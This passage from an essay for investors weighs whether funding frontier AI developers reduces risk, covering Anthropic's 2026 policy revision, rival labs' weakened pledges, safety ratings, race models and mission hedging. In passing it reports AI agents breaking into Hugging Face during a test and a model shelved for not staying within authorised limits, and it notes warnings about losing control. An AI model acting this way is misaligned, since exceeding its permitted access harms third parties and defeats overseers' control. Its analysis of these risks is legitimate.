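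On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge to pause. It gave several reasons:

- Its staff often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low. But passing these tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous.
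- Governments had done less than it hoped. It had expected evidence of danger to lead to joint action.
- Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that nobody can currently protect a model from the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that the old policy discouraged honesty. A company that admitted its model had crossed a threshold would face expensive safeguards or a pause, so it had an incentive not to admit it.

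Jared Kaplan gave a simpler explanation, telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company weakened a promise because keeping it might have meant losing its position, which is close to what critics had predicted.

Under the new policy, Anthropic keeps the safeguards it already uses and promises to maintain them whatever rivals do. Stronger safeguards are now recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals didn't follow, but it now starts from a lower standard and will raise it if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to try to match any rival's safeguard that works better and costs about the same.

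In exchange, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a list of nonbinding safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. By May 2026 it had started two ambitious security projects on schedule, then moved their next deadline from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more urgent security improvements. It had also reviewed how long it should keep user data and decided not to set a new dated goal on the subject. These changes are reasonable, but they show that the roadmap commits the company to little.

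The revision matters most for AI systems that do AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that can fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Even then, Anthropic only recommends that the industry produce such an argument, although its own risk reports may include some of the same material. The Roadmap says that Anthropic's systems could plausibly automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, including AI research teams, as soon as early 2027, about a year after the company relaxed this requirement.

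### Did Anthropic break its word?

Many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did, according to TheZvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI board member who led the revision for Anthropic, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to change the policy and had warned that it might. He also accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. One reader replied under his post that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

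Both accounts can be accurate, because the text allowed the change and people who trusted the company's staff had good reason to be surprised. An investor should give little weight to any promise the company can revise on its own.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the pledge and actually pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They prefer the last, because a company that relied on the clause would be tempted to understate how much danger its models added. But they also suggest promises that Anthropic could have made but didn't, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals. Competition explains why the company wouldn't promise an unlimited pause, but not why it wouldn't commit to a safety budget.

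### What happened to the other developers' pledges

The Future of Life Institute found that four of the five developers had weakened similar promises.

| Developer | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Would pause if it couldn't provide the required safeguards | No pledge to pause since February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Would release only models with a medium risk or lower after safeguards | Since April 2025, may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
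| Google DeepMind | "Would" put development or deployment on hold | First "may" put them on hold, then no commitment |
| Meta | Would stop development at the critical risk level | Would continue "with mitigations" |
| xAI | Would fully shut down a dangerous system until it had a more targeted response | No change found, but no procedure connects its risk thresholds to decisions about release |

One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates only partly support this. OpenAI changed its framework ten months before Anthropic dropped the pledge, and Google DeepMind had also removed its commitment by then. But Anthropic had a clause about less careful rivals before OpenAI did, so if rivals copied Anthropic's policy, they may have copied this loophole too.

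xAI still has a shutdown promise on paper but received a failing grade, which is a reason not to judge developers by their pledges alone. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the index that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with a lasting one.

### Has Anthropic's influence led to better laws?

Voluntary frameworks have influenced legislation. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI all call for the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argued that the law should require such documents so that companies couldn't withdraw them later. Anthropic's retreat from its own voluntary framework in 2026 strengthens that argument.

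These laws mainly require developers to explain what they are doing. SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, was stricter. Anthropic asked legislators to amend the bill to remove the state's powers to act before any harm had happened, and never formally endorsed it. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. The governor vetoed it, and nobody can tell whether a firm endorsement from Anthropic would have changed his mind.

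Anthropic says that discussion of safety has gained little traction at the federal level. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed obligations for developers that train a model with very large amounts of computing and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research. These thresholds would cover all the leading developers and exempt small ones. Williams and Freund still think that Anthropic does too little. Anthropic now says that one company can't be careful alone, which gives it a strong reason to push hard for rules that bind every developer.

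The other developers' records look worse than Anthropic's. The Future of Life Institute says that the reassuring public statements of leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI don't match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It doesn't make this criticism of Anthropic.

A dangerous model has so far done more than lobbying to make the US government act. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. In June the company released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension, citing national security. The department later placed similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model. These orders support Anthropic's claim that governments respond to evidence from frontier models, but the government issued them only after a company had built a model dangerous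 enough to alarm it.

### What would happen if one developer stopped?

If Anthropic closed, most of its customers would probably move to OpenAI and Google. The Future of Life Institute scores Anthropic 2.66 out of 4.3 on safety, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, so by this measure the customers would end up with a somewhat less careful developer. The difference would be much larger if they moved to xAI, which scored 0.65. Anthropic's warning about "the weakest protections" therefore depends on which rival would replace it, and its nearest rivals don't have the weakest protections.

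No leading developer has stopped, but some have paused. Anthropic has paused twice, once with the release of Mythos and once with the training of its next model. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a planned model because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits.

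These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the companies' argument. Early in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no AI company could slow down by itself without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic and OpenAI then each slowed down for weeks without a new law and kept their place at the frontier. But the pauses were far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference. A company that slowed down for two years might lose most of its customers, rather than the few it might lose in a few weeks.

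OpenAI's pause also shows that an embarrassing accident can be enough to make a company stop, even if it doesn't have the best reputation for safety. Relying on accidents is risky, though, because the first serious one might do too much damage for its lessons to help.

The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said they could support a longer pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. Their proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

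Anthropic took a more useful step in September, when it promised to admit outside evaluators whether or not its rivals did. Altman then said that OpenAI would match the commitment. This is the best recent example of one company following another's lead, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would also follow Anthropic into a long pause, which would be a much greater sacrifice than admitting evaluators.

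### How do the developers compare?

The Future of Life Institute's index is the newest broad comparison of the developers' safety practices. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Their evidence ended on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the pauses later that year.

| Developer | Overall grade | Grade for existential safety | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Support for outside safety research |
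|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | 46 | Paid fellowships; free use of models |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | 28 | $7.5 million to a fund set up by the UK's AI Security Institute; free use of models |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | 40 | A fund that gives $5 million to $15 million a year |
| Meta | D+ | F | 9 | No funding found |
| xAI | F | F | 0 | No funding found |

"Existential safety" covers a company's research and plans for preventing extreme harm from future systems. Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards recursive self-improvement at the risk of irreversibly losing control. One called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another doubted that studying a model's inner workings, one of Anthropic's specialities, could keep people safe, because finding a problem doesn't prevent it.

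The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact grades. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute couldn't check what companies told it. A developer that publishes its safety work gets more credit than one that does the same work without publishing it. The institute also campaigns on AI and has its own views about what developers should do. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, later signed the statement against Anthropic, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the company's first place.

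The index's main gap for investors is that none of its indicators measures how much a developer speeds up its rivals. Anthropic could improve its grade by publishing a better safety plan in the same month it released a model that pushed its rivals to move faster. The index supports the claim that Anthropic is more careful than xAI, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's existence makes the world safer.

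The panel member Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, criticised the whole industry in remarks published by the Future of Life Institute. He said that companies had once promised to release new systems only with adequate safety measures, and now planned to release them even if that was demonstrably unsafe. Anthropic's new policy does allow something like this. The company could publish a report saying that the risk across the industry was unacceptable and still release its model, arguing that the model added little to that risk.

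### How much do they spend on safety?

Outsiders know very little about how much computing AI developers devote to safety research, beyond two figures. Anthropic says it devotes about 6% of its research computing to safety, and OpenAI promised one team 20% of its computing but never delivered it.

The Future of Life Institute asked developers how many technical staff worked mainly on safety. Of the five companies that answered its survey, only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta named their safety teams but didn't say how many people were in them. Anthropic asks investors to trust its priorities and could give a headcount without revealing secrets about its models, so its failure to do so is hard to excuse.

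The sums developers give to outside researchers are easier to find, and small. OpenAI's $7.5 million is 0.025% of the $30 billion it was trying to raise in the autumn of 2026. The OpenAI Foundation promised in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion within a year. "AI resilience" is a main focus, but the foundation also funds medical research and didn't say how it would divide the total.

Even accurate figures would need careful reading, because a company can call the same project safety research or product development. For example, classifiers that block requests about weapons reduce a real danger, but they also allow the company to sell a model it might otherwise have to withhold. An auditor would have to decide how much of their cost to count as safety spending.

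### What nobody can observe

Some of the disputed claims can be tested. Researchers could repeat safety experiments on weaker models and see which results hold for stronger ones. Developers could give independent scientists full access for a year and compare the scientists' findings with those of their own staff. Anthropic could ask recruits what job they would otherwise have taken, to learn how many it had drawn into capabilities work from outside the industry.

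Other claims are about what would have happened without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. One is that OpenAI would have moved more slowly. The order of releases doesn't settle this, because two companies would release similar models at similar times whether they pushed each other forward or worked independently at the same speed. Anthropic's claim to have started a race to the top has the same problem. Its policy came first, but governments and campaigners also wanted such policies, so other companies might have adopted them anyway.

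Nobody can know in advance how governments would react if a frontier AI developer shut down. A developer could try this only once, and if it failed, the company would have given up its research and influence for nothing. Anthropic's leaders treat this risk as a reason to continue, but they would have the same reason even if a shutdown would in fact have worked.

The industry's history is the closest thing to a repeated experiment on this question. OpenAI's founders worried about leaving advanced AI to Google. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that put more emphasis on safety. Musk said that xAI would be a safer alternative to Google and OpenAI. xAI became a benefit corporation in 2023 but quietly gave up that status the following year. Each group argued that a more careful company should join the race, and each added a competitor, so an investor who accepted the argument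 every time would have funded all three.

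## How can an investor weigh safety research against the race in one calculation?

An investor can't observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic, but they can work out which assumptions would have to be true for funding a developer to reduce the danger. Formal models of the race show which of these assumptions matter most.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a caution level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Caution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its caution, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a caution level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster.

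Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity towards each other. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and *µ* (mu), so when *µ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its caution *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But with *n* equal teams it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when:

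**s = µ / (e × n)**, up to a maximum of 1

The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing its choice alone. Adding teams makes each one less cautious, because it has a smaller chance of winning and so loses less by making its own AI more dangerous.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where *µ* is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
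|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk more than anything the teams learn about each other does, except when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that secrecy makes a slow pace harder to sustain. Its two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A firm that can hide new capabilities until it releases them can build a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues reach a different conclusion because their teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close just tempts them to cut corners. Real developers release new models every few months and watch each other closely, so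 Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide to whether investors should ask for transparency.

### Models with money and safety research

In the 2013 model, teams can become safer only by going slower, and there are no investors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread across more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Giving each firm more resources always makes powerful AI arrive sooner, but whether it also makes that AI more dangerous depends on how many firms are competing. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources can reduce the danger when there are few firms, because each then has enough for both speed and safety. When there are many, firms continue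 even if they expect the result to be bad for them, because a disaster caused by a rival would harm them anyway.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that each put 50% of their computing into capabilities and 5% into safety. In the model, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three shared the limit on capabilities research that is best for them as a group, this would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. The 75% comes from a scenario, not an estimate, so the differences between cases are more informative than the figures themselves.

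If one developer almost stops its capabilities research, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing. The risk falls to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of what the common limit would achieve. Making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same pace, but they respond by racing faster, so the risk falls only to 66%. Gan therefore expects little from the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. It might make developers safer, but it doesn't reduce what each of them gains by moving faster.

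### The break-even calculation

None of these models tracks an investor's money. The simple calculation below does, starting with one extra dollar that reaches a developer. It is an illustration, not a published result.

- *f* is the share of the dollar that the developer spends on safety research.
- *b* is the risk that each safety dollar removes.
- *g* is the risk that each dollar of extra capabilities work adds.
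- *d* is the share of the developer's capabilities work that only displaces rivals' work, for example by winning customers whose fees would have paid for it.
- *r* is the extra capabilities work that rivals do in response, for each dollar the developer spends on its own.

Funding the developer reduces risk if:

**f × b > (1 − f) × (1 − d + r) × g**

If the developer receives an extra $1 million and spends 5% of it on safety, $50,000 goes to safety and $950,000 to capabilities. If *d* is 0.5, half of that capabilities work displaces rivals' work, which leaves a net increase of $475,000. If *r* is 0.25, rivals add a quarter of the $950,000, or $237,500, so capabilities work across the industry rises by $712,500. To offset that increase, each safety dollar has to remove about 14 times as much risk as a capabilities dollar adds.

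The table shows how many times larger than *g* the benefit *b* must be under different assumptions. The last column uses the 20% share that OpenAI promised one safety team but never delivered.

| Belief about the race | d | r | Multiple needed if f = 5% | Multiple needed if f = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals carry on exactly as before | 0 | 0 | 19 | 4 |
| The developer takes some business and provokes some extra work | 0.5 | 0.25 | 14 | 3 |
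| Rivals would have done nearly all of the work | 0.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Rivals match every dollar | 0 | 1 | 38 | 8 |

The value of *f* should reflect how a company would spend an additional dollar. Anthropic's figure of 6% of research computing is an average, and a company might put new money almost entirely into a larger training run.

Most invested dollars don't add to the money a developer would have had anyway, but this doesn't change whether the good outweighs the harm. If each dollar adds only five cents to the developer's funding, both the good and the harm shrink to a twentieth. If Anthropic would have found the money without Jaan Tallinn, as he says, then his investment had little effect, but that effect could still have been good or bad.

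### What investors are really disagreeing about

Anthropic's warning that less careful developers would set the pace if it stopped is mostly a claim that *d* is high. That claim is more plausible over a few months than over several years. While chip factories are working at full capacity, rivals can't have the chips that one developer buys. But high demand also pays for new factories, and once those are running, the same purchases displace less.

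Critics who say that a strong new competitor makes everyone hurry are claiming that *r* is high. Gan's results allow a rough check. When one developer cuts its research sharply, its two rivals together cut theirs by between a fifth and three-fifths as much. If rivals responded as strongly to extra work as they do to cuts, *r* minus *d* would be between 0.2 and 0.6. At an *f* of 5%, *b* would then have to be 23 to 30 times *g*.

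However, even the direction of this response depends on the size of the prize. In Gan's model, rivals follow a small act of restraint if winning is worth more than three times what each of the three developers keeps if it survives without winning. If the prize is smaller, they speed up instead. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes another way for *r* to be negative, in which firms hold back to learn from a rival's experiments.

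Which developer gets the money may also matter. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing an idealised AI race chose unsafe development when they fell behind. If companies behave similarly, funding the leader could provoke more recklessness than funding a laggard. This evidence is only suggestive, because people playing a short game have much less to lose than a real developer.

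Some of Anthropic's defenders say that rivals copied the company's safety policy, and also that rivals would build equally powerful models just as quickly without Anthropic. Both claims could be true, but only if rivals respond to Anthropic's safety work and not to its products, and an investor should ask why they would.

People often disagree about *b* because they disagree about whether a developer would act on what its safety researchers find. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that tests for dangerous capabilities lose much of their value if the developer won't stop when a test indicates danger. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that better safety techniques may not always reduce the risk to humanity, because selfish actors will accept greater risks than everyone else would want. If a technique halved the danger, such an actor could decide to launch a system it would otherwise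 have held back.

Nobody has measured *b*. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that in most of his scenarios society should spend at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk. His central case relies on a guess that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk. In his model, spending is not worthwhile when the risk is low and the available methods are ineffective. His case for more safety spending is a much better argument for funding safety researchers directly than for investing a dollar when 95 cents of it goes to other things.

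An investor's overall fear of AI matters less here than one might expect. Two investors can agree on the ratio between *b* and *g* even if one thinks AI is ten times as dangerous as the other does, because the more worried investor will probably set both values higher.

### What the calculation leaves out

Some safety research also makes models more capable. If each safety dollar advanced capabilities as much as an ordinary capabilities dollar, the multiple of 14 would rise only to 15, because safety is such a small part of the spending. If it advanced them ten times as much, the multiple would be about 22. Dual use is a serious objection only when safety work speeds up capabilities far more than ordinary research would, as steering models with human ratings arguably did.

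The calculation also treats every developer's capabilities work as equally dangerous. Suppose a dollar of rivals' work adds twice as much risk as a dollar of the developer's. With *d* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.25, the multiple falls from 14 to 9.5. With *d* at 0.9 and *r* at 0, displacing the rivals reduces risk even if the developer's safety research is worthless. This is the strongest argument for funding the most careful company, but it requires the developer to be much more careful than whoever loses business to it. The Future of Life Institute's scores for Anthropic and OpenAI are fairly close, so they give little reason to think that OpenAI's work is twice as dangerous as Anthropic's.

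A calculation of what each extra dollar does can't capture a developer's influence on law. The developer's support or opposition might decide whether a safety bill passes, but an extra $1 million of investment is unlikely to change which side it takes. Investors who expect a large political effect should judge the company's lobbying record separately.

### How much do the benefits of faster AI count?

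So far, faster progress has counted only as a danger. People who expect AI to cure diseases and end poverty think this leaves out most of what matters. They would subtract the benefit of a dollar spent on capabilities from *g*, and if the benefit is larger than *g*, capabilities work becomes a reason to invest.

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and extend this to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when:

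**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This is true for any risk below about 97%. But that threshold comes from comparing launching now with never launching, and an investor can only make AI arrive a little earlier or later. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, then having it a year sooner is worth an extra risk of up to about 0.75 percentage points to people now alive. If a year of safety work would reduce the risk from 10% to 9%, waiting would save more of them than would die during the delay.

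In Bostrom's models of timing, some delay is often best, usually less than ten years. The best delay is longest when the initial risk is high and safety research makes slow but real progress. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The tolerable level of risk depends heavily on how much people value getting richer. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Someone whose satisfaction rises by the same amount with each doubling of income would accept a 33% risk. If each doubling matters less as people get richer, the figure drops to 2% or lower. It rises again to about 25% if AI also halves death rates, because people then gain years of life as well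 as wealth.

People who give weight to future generations usually prefer more caution. If humanity could survive for millions of years, reaching a better future two years late matters very little compared with a 1% chance of never reaching it. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance, but he thinks it may be one part of a more complex view.

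Bostrom's argument shows that delay has harms that safety campaigners should include in their calculations. It is a weaker argument for funding a race, because competition makes developers hurry whether or not a pause would save lives. An investor who accepts his reasoning would want a developer that can stop before the last step.

### When even the sign is unknown

Many investors will conclude that they don't know whether funding a developer helps or harms. That doesn't make the expected effect zero. Suppose an investor thinks one of two stories is true, and measures risk in units of *g*:

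- In the hopeful story, *b* is 20, *d* is 0.9 and *r* is 0. Each extra dollar removes about 0.9 units of risk.
- In the gloomy story, *b* is 5, *d* is 0 and *r* is 0.5. Each extra dollar adds about 1.2 units.

If the two stories are equally likely, the dollar adds about 0.14 units of risk on average. Funding the developer reduces expected risk only if the investor is more than about 56% confident in the hopeful story.

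Expected value already includes how bad a catastrophe would be. Some people would still want much better odds than that because nobody can undo a catastrophe, but adding a general penalty for irreversible harm risks counting it twice. Deaths during a delay are irreversible too. Irreversibility is a better reason for caution when the investor expects to learn something useful before they have to commit. Jones cites research by Acemoglu and Lensman, who found that delaying the adoption of a transformative technology can be best if its costs are irreversible.

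If the investor in the example could wait a year and learn which case was true, they would invest only in the hopeful one. Their expected effect would change from adding 0.14 units of risk to removing 0.45 units, minus any benefit lost by waiting. Waiting is worth much less if no relevant evidence will arrive. Outside evaluators may reveal how a developer responds to warnings, but they are unlikely to establish the value of *d* or *r*.

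The same reasoning applies to a developer considering a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that a month's delay reduces total risk only if the extra safety research removes more risk than existing systems create during that month.

How much a mistake matters also depends on the type of investment. An investor can easily sell listed shares, but a company may already have spent a private investor's money on chips. Uncertainty about whether an investment does more good than harm is therefore a stronger reason to hesitate before giving a company new money than before buying shares from another investor.

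### Deciding in advance when to sell

An investor who buys despite these doubts can write down beforehand what would make them sell. This is useful even if the company never sees the list, because it is easy to find reasons to keep shares that have doubled in price. Each condition should be something that outsiders can check and that would change one of the values in the calculation.

| What to watch | Value it affects | Example of a condition for selling |
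|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of research computing | f | The developer publishes no audited figure by the end of 2027, or the figure falls below 5% two years in a row |
| Response to its own warnings | b | It releases a model after its own tests called for safeguards that it doesn't have |
| Outside evaluators | b | It withdraws the access that it promised them |
| Pace compared with rivals | r | It releases a model well ahead of every competitor's without first allowing time for outside testing |

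Anthropic's postponed training run is an early chance to use such a rule. A shareholder could decide now to sell if Anthropic resumes training without explaining how it met the safety goals behind the delay.

A developer could meet the first condition by relabelling product work as safety research, so the investor should define in advance what counts as safety research. They should also write down what would persuade them to buy again, or the rule will cover only bad news. Sharing the list with a friend or publishing it makes it harder to rewrite later.

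Employees with unvested shares and investors in private rounds often can't sell when a condition is met. They can apply the same conditions to decisions they control, such as whether to stay in the job or join the next funding round.

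## Is it defensible to invest in AI companies and give the profits to AI safety?

Some people who fear advanced AI buy shares in the companies building it and plan to give the profits to safety work. They expect the company to raise the money anyway, and would rather the profits went to safety than to an investor who doesn't care about it. Jaan Tallinn invested in Anthropic partly for this reason. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who also writes about AI risk, turned down the same chance. Both have explained their decisions online.

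### Two answers to the same invitation

Tallinn joined Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. He describes his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, and he defends it with three premises:

- Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. Without him, venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start, as they funded other companies founded by people who left OpenAI.
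- The amount he gives away grows with his wealth.
- His giving matters more if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should do best.

He accepts that critics of the policy have a fair point if they ask what everyone in his position should do, rather than what his own investment changes. He also says that "sign uncertainty sucks", meaning that he can't be sure whether his money does good or harm. Before investing, he discussed with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known pessimists about AI, whether his name would signal approval. It isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined.

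Tallinn's first premise is probably right about the money. But he also thinks Anthropic's founders chose investors like him because they didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to play a big part in their early strategy. If so, he gave them freedom that other investors might not have, and he should count what they did with it as partly an effect of his investment.

Early money from people who cared about safety may also have helped Anthropic recruit. One critic argued that most of its first employees joined because safety advocates seemed to endorse it, and that the endorsement therefore accounts for much of the company's value. Tallinn accepts that pointing to "aligned" investors could have helped early recruitment, but he isn't sure that it did. Nobody has published evidence either way, although Anthropic could ask its first few dozen employees what persuaded them.

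Dai declined mainly because he didn't want to signal that starting another AI company was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. He also wanted to stay out of work he thought increased the risk of extinction, and he worried that owning the shares would bias what he thought and said about Anthropic.

Dai considered a more generous explanation for the invitation, that Anthropic wanted people worried about safety to hold it accountable. But as he remembers it, investors like him would have bought their stakes through a company set up for the purpose. Its manager would have cast all the votes, and Dai didn't know the manager to be especially concerned about AI safety. Anthropic explained that start-ups often do this. Dai thought that was true but not reassuring, because Anthropic could have let the investors direct their own votes.

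Someone replied to Dai that he could have invested and publicly disapproved. His stake would have been tiny, and he would have had more to give away. Critics answered that a company can exclude an outspoken investor from its next funding round, and that the investor would lose money by supporting regulation that hurt the company. Another participant suggested that Tallinn publish his concerns about a company before investing, so that engineers considering a job there can read them. That would make the investment seem less like an endorsement, but the investor would still have an interest in the share price.

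Dai's refusal wasn't much of a public signal either, since as far as he can recall, he first mentioned it publicly in 2023, two years after the round. It was also expensive in hindsight. He says the round valued Anthropic at about $1 billion, and the company was worth about $1.27 trillion after its first day on the Nasdaq. If later share issues had cut his stake to a quarter of its original percentage, $100,000 invested in 2021 would have become about $32 million. For comparison, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn does much of his giving, listed grants of $41 million in 2024. Neither man could have known in 2021 that the shares would do so well.

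### Mission hedging

Tallinn's second and third premises together make an argument for mission hedging, which means holding assets that pay most when one's cause most needs money, even if the companies behind them worsen the problem. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran made the general case in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017). Her title lists a charitable foundation's three options for dealing with companies that work against its mission. It can sell their shares, let its fund managers pursue returns and ignore the mission, or deliberately own more of the shares than an ordinary investor would.

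Suppose a foundation that treats lung disease caused by coal smoke owns shares in coal companies. If the companies sell more coal than expected, their shares rise and more people fall ill, so the foundation has more money when it has more patients to treat. If they sell less, the foundation loses money but also needs less of it. Roth Tran finds that the foundation should own extra shares in the companies it opposes if their returns rise with the harm, its grants do more good when the harm is greater, and its investment doesn't add too much to the harm.

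To apply this to AI, suppose that fast and slow progress are equally likely. A dollar donated to safety work does 3 units of good in the fast world, where the danger is more urgent, and 1 unit in the slow world. An investor can put $100,000 into AI shares, which become $300,000 in the fast world and $50,000 in the slow one. An index fund would become $150,000 or $110,000. The expected good from each investment is:

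**(average value of a donated dollar × average proceeds) + covariance**

The covariance is positive if more money tends to arrive when each dollar does more good. A donated dollar does 2 units of good on average. The AI shares are worth $175,000 on average, which gives 350,000 units, and their covariance adds 125,000, for a total of 475,000. The index fund is worth $130,000 on average, which gives 260,000 units, and its covariance adds 20,000, for a total of 280,000. Of the 195,000-unit gap, 90,000 comes from the AI shares' higher average return and 105,000 from their higher covariance.

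The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Good done by AI shares | Good done by index fund |
|---|---|---|
| None | 475,000 | 280,000 |
| AI shares return no more than the index on average ($225,000 or $35,000) | 355,000 | 280,000 |
| In the fast world, the chosen developer has an even chance of losing to a rival, which leaves the investor with $50,000 | 287,500 | 280,000 |
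| A donated dollar does 1 unit of good in the fast world and 3 in the slow one | 225,000 | 240,000 |
| In the fast world, the investor can't sell the AI shares in time | 25,000 | 280,000 |
| In the fast world, money from any source comes too late to help | 25,000 | 55,000 |

The second row is for people who doubt they can beat the market. They have no reason to expect AI shares to return much more than other shares, except as compensation for extra risk, but they can still expect the money to arrive when it is most useful.

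In the third row, betting on one developer removes almost all of the advantage, because AI can advance quickly while that developer falls behind. An investor who wants to hedge should therefore buy several developers and perhaps their chip suppliers. Someone who buys only Anthropic because it seems the safest is betting on that company's success rather than on AI progress in general.

Some pessimists about AI would accept the fourth row. They think safety researchers have little hope if AI progresses quickly, so they want their money to do the most good when AI stocks crash and researchers get more time. They should own assets that hold their value in a crash. Mission hedging therefore supports buying AI shares only if donations can still do a lot of good when progress is fast.

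### How much harm would cancel the benefit?

In the main example, investing $100,000 in AI shares does 195,000 units more good than investing it in the index fund. Buying the shares is worthwhile unless the investment itself does more than 1.95 units of harm per dollar.

Whether this is defensible depends on how much of the money reaches the developer. If each dollar spent on listed shares adds five cents to the developer's funds, those five cents would have to do 1.95 units of harm to cancel the benefit. That is 39 units per dollar the developer receives, about 20 times the good an average donated dollar does.

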